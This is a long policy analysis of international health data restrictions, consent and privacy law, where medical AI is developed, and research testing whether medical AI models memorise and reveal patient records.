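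Federated learning can work at scale. Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that 20 institutions around the world had together trained a model to predict how much oxygen Covid patients would need. Its average AUC was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single institution. However, the model updates that hospitals send back can leak data. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that an attacker could rebuild training images from such updates. Hospitals can hide individual updates by combining them under encryption or adding random noise, though noise reduces accuracy.

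Federated learning doesn't remove the need for permission. China requires approval for joint research that uses its genetic resources, even if no sequence data leaves the country. An institution in Shanghai can't use federated learning to train on data in an NIH repository, because it can't get access to the repository. The method is most useful where the law restricts the movement of records but allows the collaboration.

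A company can also open a subsidiary in the country that has the data. This works better for Chinese companies in the United States than for American companies in China. An American-registered subsidiary generally counts as American even if its parent is Chinese, so it can license patient records as long as it keeps them from the parent. A wholly American-owned company in Shanghai counts as foreign under Chinese rules and needs a Chinese partner for genetic research.

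Under these options, an American and a Chinese university could still carry out the test project together, but it would be awkward. Neither could simply send its million records to the other. Each could train the same model at home and exchange updates, if lawyers in both countries accepted that the updates did not reveal anyone's records. The genetic resources rules would apply only if the team added genomes.

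### Is the security case strong enough?

The Justice Department argues that hostile governments can use health data to blackmail officials, track people and train AI for military purposes. According to a report to Congress that it cites, the presence of Chinese genomics companies in the United States raises the risk of health data reaching China. BGI is the usual example. Reuters reported in 2021 that the company had developed a prenatal test with the Chinese military and collected genetic data from women who took it. BGI said it had never given the data to the authorities for national security purposes.

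China has the opposite complaint about BGI. In 2018 it disclosed penalties against the company and a Shanghai hospital for unapproved research with Oxford University, in which they had sent some genetic information abroad online. The state-run newspaper's article *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) also justifies the controls with a smuggling ring that exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women. The smuggling was a crime, but it is weak evidence of a foreign plan to exploit Chinese genomes, because smuggling of this kind has usually served parents who want to know a baby's sex, which Chinese clinics may not tell them.

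A more ordinary worry is commercial loss. A country that lets others train AI on its patients' data may end up buying the resulting drugs or software. McKibbin and Shabani's account of genomes as a strategic resource fits this motive, which the security argument can obscure. China's requirement that foreign partners share their results makes more sense as a way to keep the benefits than as a defence against spies.

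The security case for restricting health data is strongest for large datasets sold through brokers, where the seller knows little about the final user. It is weaker for research repositories that already vet applicants, although the UK Biobank breach showed that vetting does little when colleagues share a login. Neither restricting sales nor vetting applicants stops theft. In 2015, hackers whom American prosecutors described as part of a China-based group stole the personal details of nearly 79 million people from the insurer Anthem.

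Scientists who study rare diseases can lose a great deal when countries stop sharing health data. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 450 patients in the EU, 340 in the United States and 1,400 in China, and a doctor who finds an unusual variant may need a second patient with it to confirm the cause. The Matchmaker Exchange, a network of databases, lets doctors search for a match by gene and symptoms without moving whole genomes, but training a model on these diseases also requires detailed records.

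Barriers also make medical AI less accurate for people missing from the original data. Martin and colleagues found in 2019 that genetic risk scores, built mostly on data from people of European descent, were about half as accurate for people of East Asian descent. China is an obvious source of data for correcting this. Testing a finished model abroad is easier than sharing the data to train one, because hospitals can run the model on their own patients and report its accuracy. PANDA's developers included a hospital in Prague in their test, and an American hospital could still run such a test without giving DAMO any records.

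### What has happened so far

The barriers ended some projects immediately. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* quotes an NIH spokesperson confirming that the agency was ending existing projects as well as refusing new ones. The affected databases cover cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and include a cancer database that Chinese scientists used heavily.

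A fall in the number of papers using that database would be a poor measure of the scientific loss. Spick and colleagues (2025) found a surge of formulaic papers based on NHANES, an open American health survey. Most came from Chinese institutions, and many reported associations that were probably false. Losing access to the cancer data will prevent some papers like these as well as good ones.

The better evidence on joint research comes from an earlier dispute, in which the NIH investigated American scientists from 2018 over undisclosed ties to China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's work had less impact, though the number of papers they published changed less. The investigations threatened careers, so losing a dataset could have a smaller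 effect, but the result suggests that political tension alone can damage research that remains legal.

The United States has tried to spare drug trials through its exemptions, and China through its filing procedure, but the protection is limited. In June 2025 the FDA said it would halt new trials that sent Americans' cells to China and other hostile countries for genetic engineering, although the Justice Department's exemption had allowed such trials. China issued fewer genetic resources permits after 2023, especially for collecting samples. The 2023 rules had narrowed what needed a permit, so the drop may reflect less paperwork rather than less research.

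Nobody has published a count of the medical AI models that the barriers delayed or prevented. American developers lost little from China's rules, because they had rarely had access to Chinese records and the largest American models use domestic data. Chinese academics probably lost more when the NIH closed its repositories to them, since many relied on American data that was easier to get than their own hospitals' records. Companies such as Alibaba can make up for the lost data through agreements at home, but a university team without the backing of a large hospital has fewer alternatives.

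## Does medical AI get built where the data are?

Barriers between countries matter most if developers have to be where the patients are. Many policymakers assume something close to this. In *China and Medical AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schuerger, Venkatram and Quinn (2024) call biological data a "limiting factor" for medical AI and expect the countries that lead in it to set global standards. If access to data also determines where developers work, we should expect them to cluster in the countries where records are easiest to get and to shift their work when access changes.

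Schuerger and colleagues describe Chinese researchers using open databases from around the world while China closes its own to foreigners. This complicates the claim that medical AI gets built where the data are, because a team in Shanghai needs access to American data to train on it but doesn't need to be in America.

### Where the data and the developers are

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, reviewed studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic AI on American patients. They could tell where the patients came from in 56 studies. Forty of those used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients.

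HIPAA applies equally in all 50 states, so it can't explain this pattern. The three states have large teaching hospitals next to strong computer science departments, and researchers tend to start with their own hospital's records. That supports a modest version of the claim, that data and developers are found together because the same institutions have both.

The match is much weaker across countries. In *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022) examined 7,314 clinical AI papers published in 2019 and recorded where each dataset came from and where each paper's authors worked. The ratio in the last column would be close to 1 if researchers mostly used data from their own country.

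| Country | Share of datasets | Share of authors | Authors divided by datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.45 |
| China | 13.7% | 24.0% | 1.75 |

The United States' share of the data was more than twice its share of the authors, while China had a larger share of the authors than of the data. Much of the gap probably comes from datasets such as MIMIC, which American institutions let researchers anywhere download. These figures predate China's 2021 privacy law and the American restrictions of 2025, so they come from a more open period.

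Newer counts suggest that Chinese researchers continued to rely on foreign data. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted 23,005 papers published in 2025 from nine health datasets, three times the number in 2022. Only one of the nine, a survey of older people, is Chinese, yet papers from China grew 4.2-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for the rest of the world. About half of the 2025 papers were above the number expected from the earlier trend, and Spick and colleagues see signs of paper mills, businesses that produce formulaic articles for sale. The growth is therefore a poor measure of useful medical AI, but it does show that being far from the data does little to hold researchers back.

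Counts of authorised devices mostly reflect where companies want to sell. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 in 2025. GE HealthCare of the United States and Siemens Healthineers of Germany have the most entries, and Canon of Japan, United Imaging of Shanghai and Aidoc of Israel also rank high. These companies are listed because they want to sell to American hospitals, wherever they trained their software.

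### Who used UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a better test of whether good data access draws developers to a country, because since 2012 researchers abroad have been able to apply for its data on the same terms as researchers in Britain. If good access drew developers, Britain should have gained many of them.

Most UK Biobank users remained outside Britain. A 2023 paper, *UK biobank*, counted over 30,000 registered researchers, 75% of them outside Britain. A later count of over 38,000 put the share at 84%. If both counts used the same definition, the number in Britain fell from roughly 7,500 to 6,100, so all the growth came from other countries.

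No single institution dominates UK Biobank's approved applications either. Corpas and Iacoangeli (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for extracting biobank-derived insights into health and disease*, used the list of these applications to test how much AI models know about UK Biobank. Oxford had the most, with 186, ahead of Cambridge with 74, and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou had 39. The list has 15,046 entries, about three times the number of projects that UK Biobank reports, perhaps because it counts each institution in a project separately. Oxford accounts for less than 4% of either total.

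The closest thing to an experiment came in 2016 and 2017, when UK Biobank opened to exploratory research and applications from abroad rose sharply. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) gives no numbers for the rise. It attributes the rule change to new genetic data, which would have attracted applicants under the old rules too. Still, the rise is consistent with the idea that easier access leads to more research, done wherever the researchers already are.

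The China Kadoorie Biobank is about the same size and age as UK Biobank but has supported far fewer open-access projects, which also suggests that access rules affect how much a biobank is used. Kadoorie has shared individual records with researchers worldwide since 2015, but not genetic data. It also has few scans, so the rules are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

China became one of UK Biobank's largest users without hosting any of the data. A 2025 Guardian analysis found that 265 of 1,375 successful applications, nearly 20%, came from China, The Independent reported. After the breach in April 2026, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that thousands of Chinese researchers work on UK Biobank and other foreign datasets every day, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). One of them, the neurologist Jin-Tai Yu at Fudan University in Shanghai, used the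 British volunteers' blood measurements to find proteins that predict Alzheimer's disease more than ten years before symptoms, a result that UK Biobank promotes.

The closure that followed the breach is weak evidence about whether medical AI gets built where the data are, because British teams lost the platform on the same day as everyone else. Some 1,200 older projects also still held copies that they had downloaded lawfully. If developers do move when they lose access, applications to collections such as FinnGen and All of Us should rise, though any resulting papers would take a year or more to appear.

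Researchers could learn more from a rule that treats countries differently, because they could compare the output of countries with and without access. Such a rule is planned for the GP records that UK Biobank is due to receive. According to The Independent, the NHS official Michael Chapman said in December 2024 that access "will only be for countries approved by NHS England".

### What Britain kept

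Britain paid much of the cost of UK Biobank and let researchers in other countries use it on equal terms. Its data had supported more than 750 patents by September 2025, according to UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements*. UK Biobank makes no general claim on its users' inventions, so a patent belongs to whoever developed the idea, in any country.

Foreign money did come into Britain. Fourteen drug companies, matched by the government, are paying to measure up to 5,400 proteins in every participant, and researchers everywhere will be able to use the results. Calico, a Californian company that studies ageing, gave three British academic groups $8 million to build AI tools that compare people's first and second body scans. For routine heart care, doctors already use software developed on the first scans, and NHS memory clinics use the brain imaging methods. The government is also paying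 for a new £60 million headquarters in Manchester with a robotic freezer for the samples.

Work on biological samples seems easier to keep in a country than work on data files. In October 2026, while the platform was closed, Sovereign AI, a programme backed by the British government, awarded £1.57 million to IMU Biosciences to measure immune cells in 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples (EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026)). The company must return the results to UK Biobank for other researchers to use. But samples can be sent abroad too, and deCODE, in Iceland, sequenced about half of UK Biobank's genomes.

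Britain therefore kept the UK Biobank collection, a share of the laboratory work and some useful clinical tools. It didn't get an AI industry in proportion to the data it supplied, and the biobank's rules weren't designed to produce one. Volunteers had agreed to support health research, which can benefit British patients even if a company in Boston does it.

### AlphaGenome Atlas

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas, which the London laboratory released in September 2026, looks at first like an example of British data leading to British AI. The Atlas gives each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome one score for its likely impact. It does this by combining AlphaGenome, which predicts how DNA controls gene activity, with AlphaMissense, an earlier model of changes that alter proteins.

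Constantin (2026) reports in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* that UK Biobank contributed to testing the Atlas. Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter applied the Atlas to the genomes of more than 54,000 participants and found 22% more associations in the DNA that does not code for proteins. Looking only at the highest-scoring 1% of changes, he identified 19 regions linked to body mass index. Separately, a team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts used the score to find a harmful variant in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy, and confirmed it in laboratory experiments.

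DeepMind trained AlphaGenome mainly on measurements of gene activity from public research consortia such as ENCODE and GTEx, which the NIH largely funded. The team in London could use these data without an agreement with any hospital. DeepMind is in London because its founders started the company there in 2010 and Google kept it there after buying it in 2014, and neither decision had much to do with health data.

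The British genomes still mattered because Hawkes needed a large collection of genomes linked to body measurements to show that the scores help to find real associations. Academics can use the Atlas for free, while commercial users will get it through Google Cloud, so any direct revenue will go to an American company.

### What facial recognition companies gained from police data

The strongest evidence that data can build an industry comes from outside medicine. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won police contracts. These companies can often train their software on police video and images, then reuse what they learn in products for shops or offices.

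Companies that win contracts may already be better, and a contract also brings money and prestige. To separate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues used the number of surveillance cameras to estimate how much video each police agency could collect. They then compared companies' software releases before and after contracts with agencies that had a lot of data and agencies that had little.

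Beraja and colleagues found that data-rich contracts led companies to develop substantially more commercial software than data-poor contracts did. Either kind of contract could increase a company's output, so they estimated the effect of the extra data as the difference between the two groups' gains. In a hypothetical case where companies with data-rich contracts went from four commercial products to ten, and those with data-poor contracts went from four to eight, the estimated effect would be two products.

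This is good evidence that government data can help the companies that get it. But the study compares companies within China, so it can't show that the data made China a better location than another country. The companies may also have benefited from harder or more prestigious work at data-rich agencies, although Beraja and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations.

The finding carries over to medicine only in part. A Chinese company that builds software for a hospital can also train AI on the hospital's records, as SenseTime's partnership with West China Hospital might allow. But a program that recognises faces for the police needs only modest changes to work in an office, whereas one that finds pancreatic tumours doesn't detect strokes. Medical labels also cost more, since PANDA's developers needed surgical results for each cancer patient. A medical product also needs a regulator's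 approval and someone to pay for it.

Yitu's experience shows that hospital data can help a company build a product without ensuring that hospitals will buy it. The company was a leader in facial recognition and had plenty of experience training on large datasets when it moved into hospital software, yet it sold its medical business.

### Computing power, capital, talent and customers

*Computing power* explains little about where models trained on patient records are built, since many universities could have paid for the computing behind Epic's models or Foresight. It matters more when the data can't leave a platform with few processors. Before the breach, UK Biobank was working to put its data on some of Britain's and Europe's most powerful supercomputers, and to let approved outside platforms hold them, starting with members of its drug company consortium. Computing power explains much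 more about where the general-purpose language models that many doctors now use were built, because their developers trained them mostly on public text, in the few places with enough chips.

Capital is a stronger rival explanation for where medical AI gets built. American digital health start-ups raised $6.4 billion in the first half of 2025, according to the investment firm Rock Health, and 62% of it went to companies that use AI. The total is about eight times the maximum that the British government and Wellcome have promised for the Health Data Research Service. Capital also crosses borders more easily than patient records, as Calico's grant and Amgen's purchase of deCODE show, so a country with good data may attract money without keeping control of the companies.

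Public research money has a similar effect on talent. In *Statement for the Record*, written evidence for a US congressional commission on China, Moreau (2026) ranks China second only to the United States in biological and health research and attributes its rise to research funding. The rise continued after China made its privacy law stricter in 2021, so permissive law is unlikely to be the main cause. Lax enforcement may still be, since hospitals continued to waive consent. Moreau also thinks that China still lags in drugs and biotechnology, although they have been a government priority for twenty years.

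Hospital purchasing affects where companies finish and sell their products. Epic can add its models to software that American hospitals already pay for. Chinese developers have a harder time selling because public insurance doesn't reimburse their products.

Drug companies provide some of the best evidence that medical AI gets built where the data are. AstraZeneca is based in Cambridge, England, close to the NHS and UK Biobank, but it went to Tempus in Chicago for cancer data, and no NHS body sold anything comparable. Complete registers also drew drug companies to FinnGen.

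Capital and talent alone do not easily explain Epic's role in medical AI. The company is in Verona, Wisconsin, far from the main centres of AI, and it grew without venture capital. Its advantage was that it already ran the patient records database. Federal law permitted this advantage but did not create it.

### Training, testing and use

The stages of developing a medical AI model can be spread widely, as the models in the table show. Much of the disagreement about where medical AI is built comes from treating it as if it were built in one place.

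| Model | Source of training data | Team | Tested on data from | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's Curiosity models | United States | United States | United States | Research by members of Cosmos |
| Foresight | England | England | England (not completed) | None |
| Delphi-2M | Britain | Germany, Britain, Denmark and Switzerland | Britain and Denmark | Research |
| PANDA | Shanghai | China, with researchers in the United States | Mainland China, Taiwan and Prague | Chinese hospitals |
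| AlphaGenome | Public laboratory data, much of it American | London | Britain and the United States | Research worldwide |

The Curiosity models and Foresight each had their data, team and tests in one country, and both used records that outsiders could not take away. The other three were less restricted. Data moved to the developer even more clearly when DAMO used Stanford's scans to train a version of RADAR.

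Developers can test a tool across several countries more easily than they can train it across them, but many don't. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice and found that the United States and China ran the most. More than 60% of the trials took place at a single centre. After testing, hospitals adopt a tool if it fits their software, budgets and staff and, as with PANDA, works with scans they already do.

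The evidence supports a weaker link between where health data are held and where medical AI is built than policymakers usually claim. Developers need access to a set of records to build a model from it, but whether they must work near the records depends on the rules about what can leave. Where the records or the trained model's weights can be moved elsewhere, capital and talent have more influence on where developers work.

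Secure environments affect where medical AI is built less than they appear to. A team in Boston can log in to a platform in Britain, train its model on British servers and keep its jobs, patents and most of its expertise in Massachusetts. Only a limit on who may log in, like the one NHS England plans for GP records, would prevent that. Even then, the excluded team might use another country's data instead of moving to Britain, and British researchers would still need the money and computers to do the work themselves.

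## Do stricter consent and privacy rules slow research?

Even if data rules don't drive developers to another country, they may slow them down or leave gaps in their data. Comparing strict places with lax ones can't show whether the rules cause these problems, because governments don't adopt privacy laws at random. A state where people worry about their medical records may pass a strict law, and its patients might have resisted electronic records even without one. The better studies follow hospitals or companies before and after a law takes effect and compare them with others that the law affected less.

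### American state privacy laws

HIPAA sets a national minimum, and some states add stricter limits on what hospitals may disclose. Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, used the differences between states to measure how privacy law affects hospitals' adoption of electronic records. The stricter laws reduced adoption by 24%, according to *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

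Electronic medical records software is more useful to a hospital if its neighbours can exchange files with it. The University of Virginia reported that in states without extra privacy laws, one hospital's adoption made a neighbouring hospital 7% more likely to adopt, but that this effect disappeared in states with such laws. Compliance also costs money. In Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*, Tucker gave the example of a law that lets only certain staff see certain information, which may require a hospital to build filters and access controls.

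To account for other differences between states, Miller and Tucker also used sign-ups to the Do Not Call list, the federal register of people who refuse telemarketing calls. Sign-ups indicate how much a state's residents value privacy, which helps predict whether the state passes a health privacy law. The results were similar. But this method works only if privacy-minded patients influence hospitals solely through the law, which is doubtful if they also complain to their doctors.

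Deven McGraw, who directed a health privacy project, told Computerwoche that the study relied on old data. Federal payments have since had more effect than the state laws, as most hospitals adopted electronic records once Congress began paying for them.

Privacy law can also affect whether patients get the tests that produce data. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2015) studied genetic tests for cancer risk. Some states make providers warn patients about privacy risks and obtain consent, while others let patients decide whether anyone may pass on their results. In federal survey data, about 54 people in 10,000 had taken a test, according to MIT News. Laws that gave patients control raised that figure by 83%, to about 99, while laws that required only notice and consent lowered it by 69%, to about 17. Because so few people were tested, the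 direction of these effects is probably more reliable than their size.

Consent rules had even better results when governments also paid for the technology. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) studied health information exchanges, networks that let separate hospitals and clinics share patients' records. It compared health care markets under different state laws, using half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Among the states with laws on exchanges, only those that combined incentives with a patient consent requirement had a net increase in working exchanges, the Mendoza College of Business reports.

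Incentives did not work better without a consent rule, which suggests that consent is not only a hindrance. But states that passed both may have had better-organised programmes. The exchanges were also built for treatment, so their growth doesn't show that researchers got more records.

### The GDPR and drug research

The GDPR took effect across the EU in May 2018, so there was no unaffected member state to use for comparison. Kao and Kang instead compared drug companies by how heavily they had relied on EU trial sites beforehand. According to their abstract in the American Economic Association's *The Economics of Pharmaceutical and Medical Innovation* (2026), companies that had relied more on EU sites started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and formed fewer new partnerships. Those that had relied on them most ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials, the mid-stage tests of whether a drug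 works, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*.

The 18%, like the estimate for Chinese facial recognition companies, compares changes in two groups, so it may not equal the fall in the exposed companies' trials.

*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) found a larger effect on research spending. Koski, of the Finnish research institute ETLA, studied 390 drug and biotechnology companies among the world's biggest research spenders. The study compared companies headquartered in Europe, Japan or South Korea, which had adopted the GDPR or a similar law, with a mostly American group. Four years after the laws took effect, the regulated companies' spending was 39% lower than expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval roughly 20% to 53%). The gap was 63% for companies without foreign affiliates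 and 50% for small and medium-sized ones. Food producers and carmakers, which use little personal data in research, showed no such gap.

Koski found no clear effect until the third year, which was 2021 for European companies, whereas Kao and Kang found an immediate drop in trials. Koski suggests that the EU court ruling of July 2020 on data transfers made the GDPR's effect worse. But American drug companies also attracted exceptional revenue and investment during the pandemic, and a comparison with carmakers can't rule this out as an explanation. Koski also sorts companies by headquarters and counts their spending worldwide, so the estimate can't show whether any research left Europe.

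Europe's declining share of the world's clinical trials is weaker evidence that stricter rules slow research, because growth in China would reduce that share even if Europe had lost no trials. Koski cites one estimate of a fall from 22% to 12% between 2013 and 2023, and another of a fall from 25% to 19%.

Outside the drug industry, the results are mixed. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) used a survey of German firms and found that the GDPR increased innovation activity but shifted it away from radical innovation. Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the economic literature in *Innovation and the GDPR* and concluded that there was surprisingly little research on the question and that some widely discussed papers had significant flaws.

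These findings apply only loosely to medical AI. A company running a trial meets every participant and can ask for consent then, so the GDPR mainly adds paperwork, contracts and restrictions on data transfers. A team that wants to develop AI with old hospital records has to find the patients before it can ask for their consent.

### Who agrees when researchers ask

Under an opt-in, researchers may use a person's records only if that person actively agrees. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 studies of requests to reuse medical records. The average consent rate was 84% under an opt-in, compared with 96.8% in the one study that used only an opt-out.

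The 84% is probably too optimistic for most projects. Two American studies supplied about two-thirds of the people, and both asked at a convenient moment. One asked parents at the end of a telephone interview about vaccinations, and the other put the question on a hospital registration form. The method made a large difference:

| How researchers asked | People approached | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
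| Opt-in on a registration or intake form | 16,738 | 90.3% |
| Opt-in by spoken request | 46,736 | 85.5% |
| Opt-in by post | 8,447 | 56.5% |
| Opt-out by post (two studies) | 3,028 | 95.6% and 96.8% |

A hospital can usually reach past patients only by post or email, so the postal figure is the most relevant one for a million old records. The only randomised comparison was less encouraging: researchers in South Australia wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records, and 21% of those who had to opt in agreed, while 95.6% of those who could opt out stayed in.

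People who opt in also differ from those who don't. In the Australian study, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those with the least schooling, and mothers on high incomes were about twice as likely as those on the lowest. In the opt-out group, participation did not differ significantly by education or income. De Man and colleagues caution that nobody directly tested whether the two procedures produced different amounts of bias.

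Even a high consent rate can leave out the sickest patients. A breast cancer registry in Auckland, New Zealand, required consent until an ethics review removed the rule, which let researchers compare women who had consented with those who had not. About one woman in ten had not consented, and some of them may never have been asked. Of the women who had not consented, 13% had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who had. Their five-year survival was 57%, compared with 83% for the rest, so an analysis of consenting patients alone overstated survival by about two percentage points.

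A made-up example shows how this distorts a predicted risk. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 are seriously ill and have a 40% chance of dying within five years. The other 9,000 have a 5% chance.

| | Everyone | After opt-in | After opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients in the data | 1,000 | 400 | 950 |
| Other patients in the data | 9,000 | 7,200 | 8,800 |
| Deaths within five years | 850 | 520 | 820 |
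| Average risk | 8.5% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

A model trained on the opt-in data would underestimate the average risk by a fifth. If the records show who is seriously ill, the model can still learn the correct 40% and 5%, though from fewer cases. If they don't, for instance because the hospital withholds doctors' notes, the model can't correct the error. Adding more patients recruited the same way wouldn't help, because they would have the same skew.

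Under the Dutch national code of conduct for research, researchers may use pseudonymised records without consent if asking for it would bias the study through a low or selective response that they couldn't correct for. The research must still serve the public interest, and patients can object.

### Volunteer cohorts and Our Future Health

Cohorts that recruit volunteers have much lower response rates than studies of existing records, because participants have to give time and blood as well as permission. UK Biobank's response rate was 5.5%. Volunteers also tend to be healthier and better off than average.

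Our Future Health, a British cohort backed by government, industry and charities, aims to recruit 5 million adults. It sent its first invitations mainly to more deprived areas and to ethnic groups that earlier studies had missed. Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2026), in *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*, compared its volunteers with census and survey figures:

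| Group | Our Future Health | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| People in the most deprived fifth of areas | 13% | 20% |
| People in the least deprived fifth of areas | 27% | 20% |
| Men who smoke | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| Women who smoke | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| People with a long-standing illness | 43% | 40% |

The volunteers had less lung cancer than the population in all three sources that Straub and colleagues checked, as their smoking habits would predict. But they reported more depression and anxiety, possibly because people waiting for NHS treatment had more reason to join. A developer therefore can't correct the data with a single adjustment that assumes volunteers are healthier.

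Straub and colleagues advise against using the cohort to estimate how common diseases are in the population, but known links, such as the one between smoking and lung disease, closely matched those in UK Biobank. This is only partly reassuring, because UK Biobank's participants are also volunteers and the same bias could affect both.

Larger cohorts still have advantages, such as including more people with rare diseases. Our Future Health includes 668 people with myasthenia gravis, a rare muscle disease, compared with 266 in UK Biobank. According to Our Future Health's *New and enhanced data sets added to our researcher database*, its secure environment held linked health records for 1.69 million volunteers by June 2026. A team could therefore get consented records for a million people, though these don't yet include GP data. At Our Future Health's estimated response rate of 4.5%, a new project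 would have to invite about 22 million people to recruit that many.

Each additional request for data also narrows the group of participants who provide it. *Prevalence of Risk Factors and Established Cardiovascular Disease* examined 413,457 participants in All of Us, the American cohort. About 84% of those who completed an extra health survey had more than 12 years of education, compared with 67% of those with linked medical records. A model that needs both kinds of data would be trained on a group less typical of the country than the full cohort is.

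### Does trust make strict rules pay?

Supporters of strict rules argue that people share more data when they believe the law protects them. The genetic testing study supports this in cases where patients controlled their results. EHRIntelligence's *Can State Policy Levers Catalyze Health Information Exchange Use?* reports that American state laws on patient participation were associated with 16% more use of health information exchanges. England's opt-outs during the care.data dispute suggest that losing public trust can reduce sharing, though few volunteers left UK Biobank after its breach.

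But the same genetic testing study found that warnings without control put people off testing. Kao and Kang found that the companies most exposed to the GDPR enrolled fewer patients, whereas they might have enrolled more if the law had made patients more confident. Companies may have cut trials for other reasons, which could have hidden a gain in confidence, but nobody has measured such a gain.

Patients who opt out because of distrust also remove less data than a strict consent rule can. The two million English opt-outs in 2021 were only about 4% of patients, while postal opt-in requests lost more than 40% of the people approached. England lost more data when the government abandoned the collection than through opt-outs. The trust argument therefore best supports rules that prevent such a collapse by giving patients real control and telling them early. It gives little support to longer forms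 or repeated signatures.

### Delays from law and delays from administration

Researchers often blame the law for delays that have several causes. If a wait would shrink with more staff and no change in the law, staffing is at least part of the cause. A rule that a committee must approve each project is a legal cause of delay, but a two-month queue for that committee is mostly a staffing problem. The wait for data after a permit is granted, which Findata's decision times leave out, depends on hospitals' staff and the state of their records. Fees deter some researchers from applying at all.

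The economic studies can't separate these causes, because a new law usually brings new forms and fees and makes lawyers cautious. Differences between countries' rules may also matter more than how strict the rules are. Bristows, a law firm, argues this about European trials, more than two-thirds of which involve sites in several countries. If that is right, a single procedure across countries could save time without weakening privacy.

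Many claims about delay are opinions rather than measurements of lost time. In a survey published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, nearly two-thirds of experts expected rules that keep data inside a country to notably disrupt health innovation, and 23% expected minor disruption. Koski also cites an estimate that NIH-funded trials fell by 47.5% in major EU countries after the GDPR, although trials overall increased. The NIH has unusual difficulty signing European data contracts, so this figure is weak evidence of how the rules affect companies or European universities.

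None of these studies measures how many months consent rules add to a medical AI project. The waiting times that access bodies must publish under the European Health Data Space could provide better evidence. But unless the bodies also publish how long each stage takes, researchers won't know whether the law or the access body caused a delay.

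## How do data rules affect the safety of medical AI?

Health data rules affect two safety risks of medical AI. A model might reveal information about the people whose records trained it, or work badly for patients unlike them. Rules that restrict access to a model protect the people in its training data but make it harder for outsiders to find out how well it works for patients elsewhere.

### How a model can reveal a patient

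A model memorises when it stores details of particular training records as well as general patterns. In medicine, it can be hard to tell the two apart. A model that predicts diabetes after a prescription for insulin has learned a general pattern. But if it predicts HIV from a record that shows only a sprained ankle, it may be repeating that person's history from the training data.

Researchers test a model for memorisation by attacking it. In an extraction attack, they supply part of a patient's record and see whether the model fills in the rest. In membership inference, they already have a person's record and try to work out whether it was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis if the training data came from an HIV clinic, but it reveals almost nothing if the data covers nearly everyone in England.

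### What recent tests found

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on the coded hospital records in MIMIC-IV. In one test, they prompted the model with a patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, leaving out any code for the condition they were looking for, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of these contained a sensitive diagnosis.

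Given only a patient's age, the model flagged no one. Given 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for mental illness, and 72% of them had such a diagnosis. Some flags were clearly sound clinical inferences, such as a prediction of HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell. The team was more concerned about a 48-year-old who had come to hospital after several falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, though nothing else in the excerpt suggested it.

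When Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the ages in two of the flagged examples, the predictions stayed much the same for people of similar age, which suggests the model relied on general patterns. Membership inference did not work significantly better than chance. The team still advises extra care with the data of patients who have rare diagnoses or are over 85, because they are easier to identify if their data leaks.

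Comparing training patients with patients the model has never seen separates memory from medical knowledge more cleanly. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model they trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They gave the model just enough of a patient's record to be unique and counted how often it then produced a depression diagnosis. They also trained a second copy in which every patient's record ended with a random label, A or B. The label was unrelated to the patient's health, so a model could recover it only by remembering the patient.

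| Test | Training patients | Patients the model had never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that revealed a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Recovery of the random label (AUC) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Recovery of the label by a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

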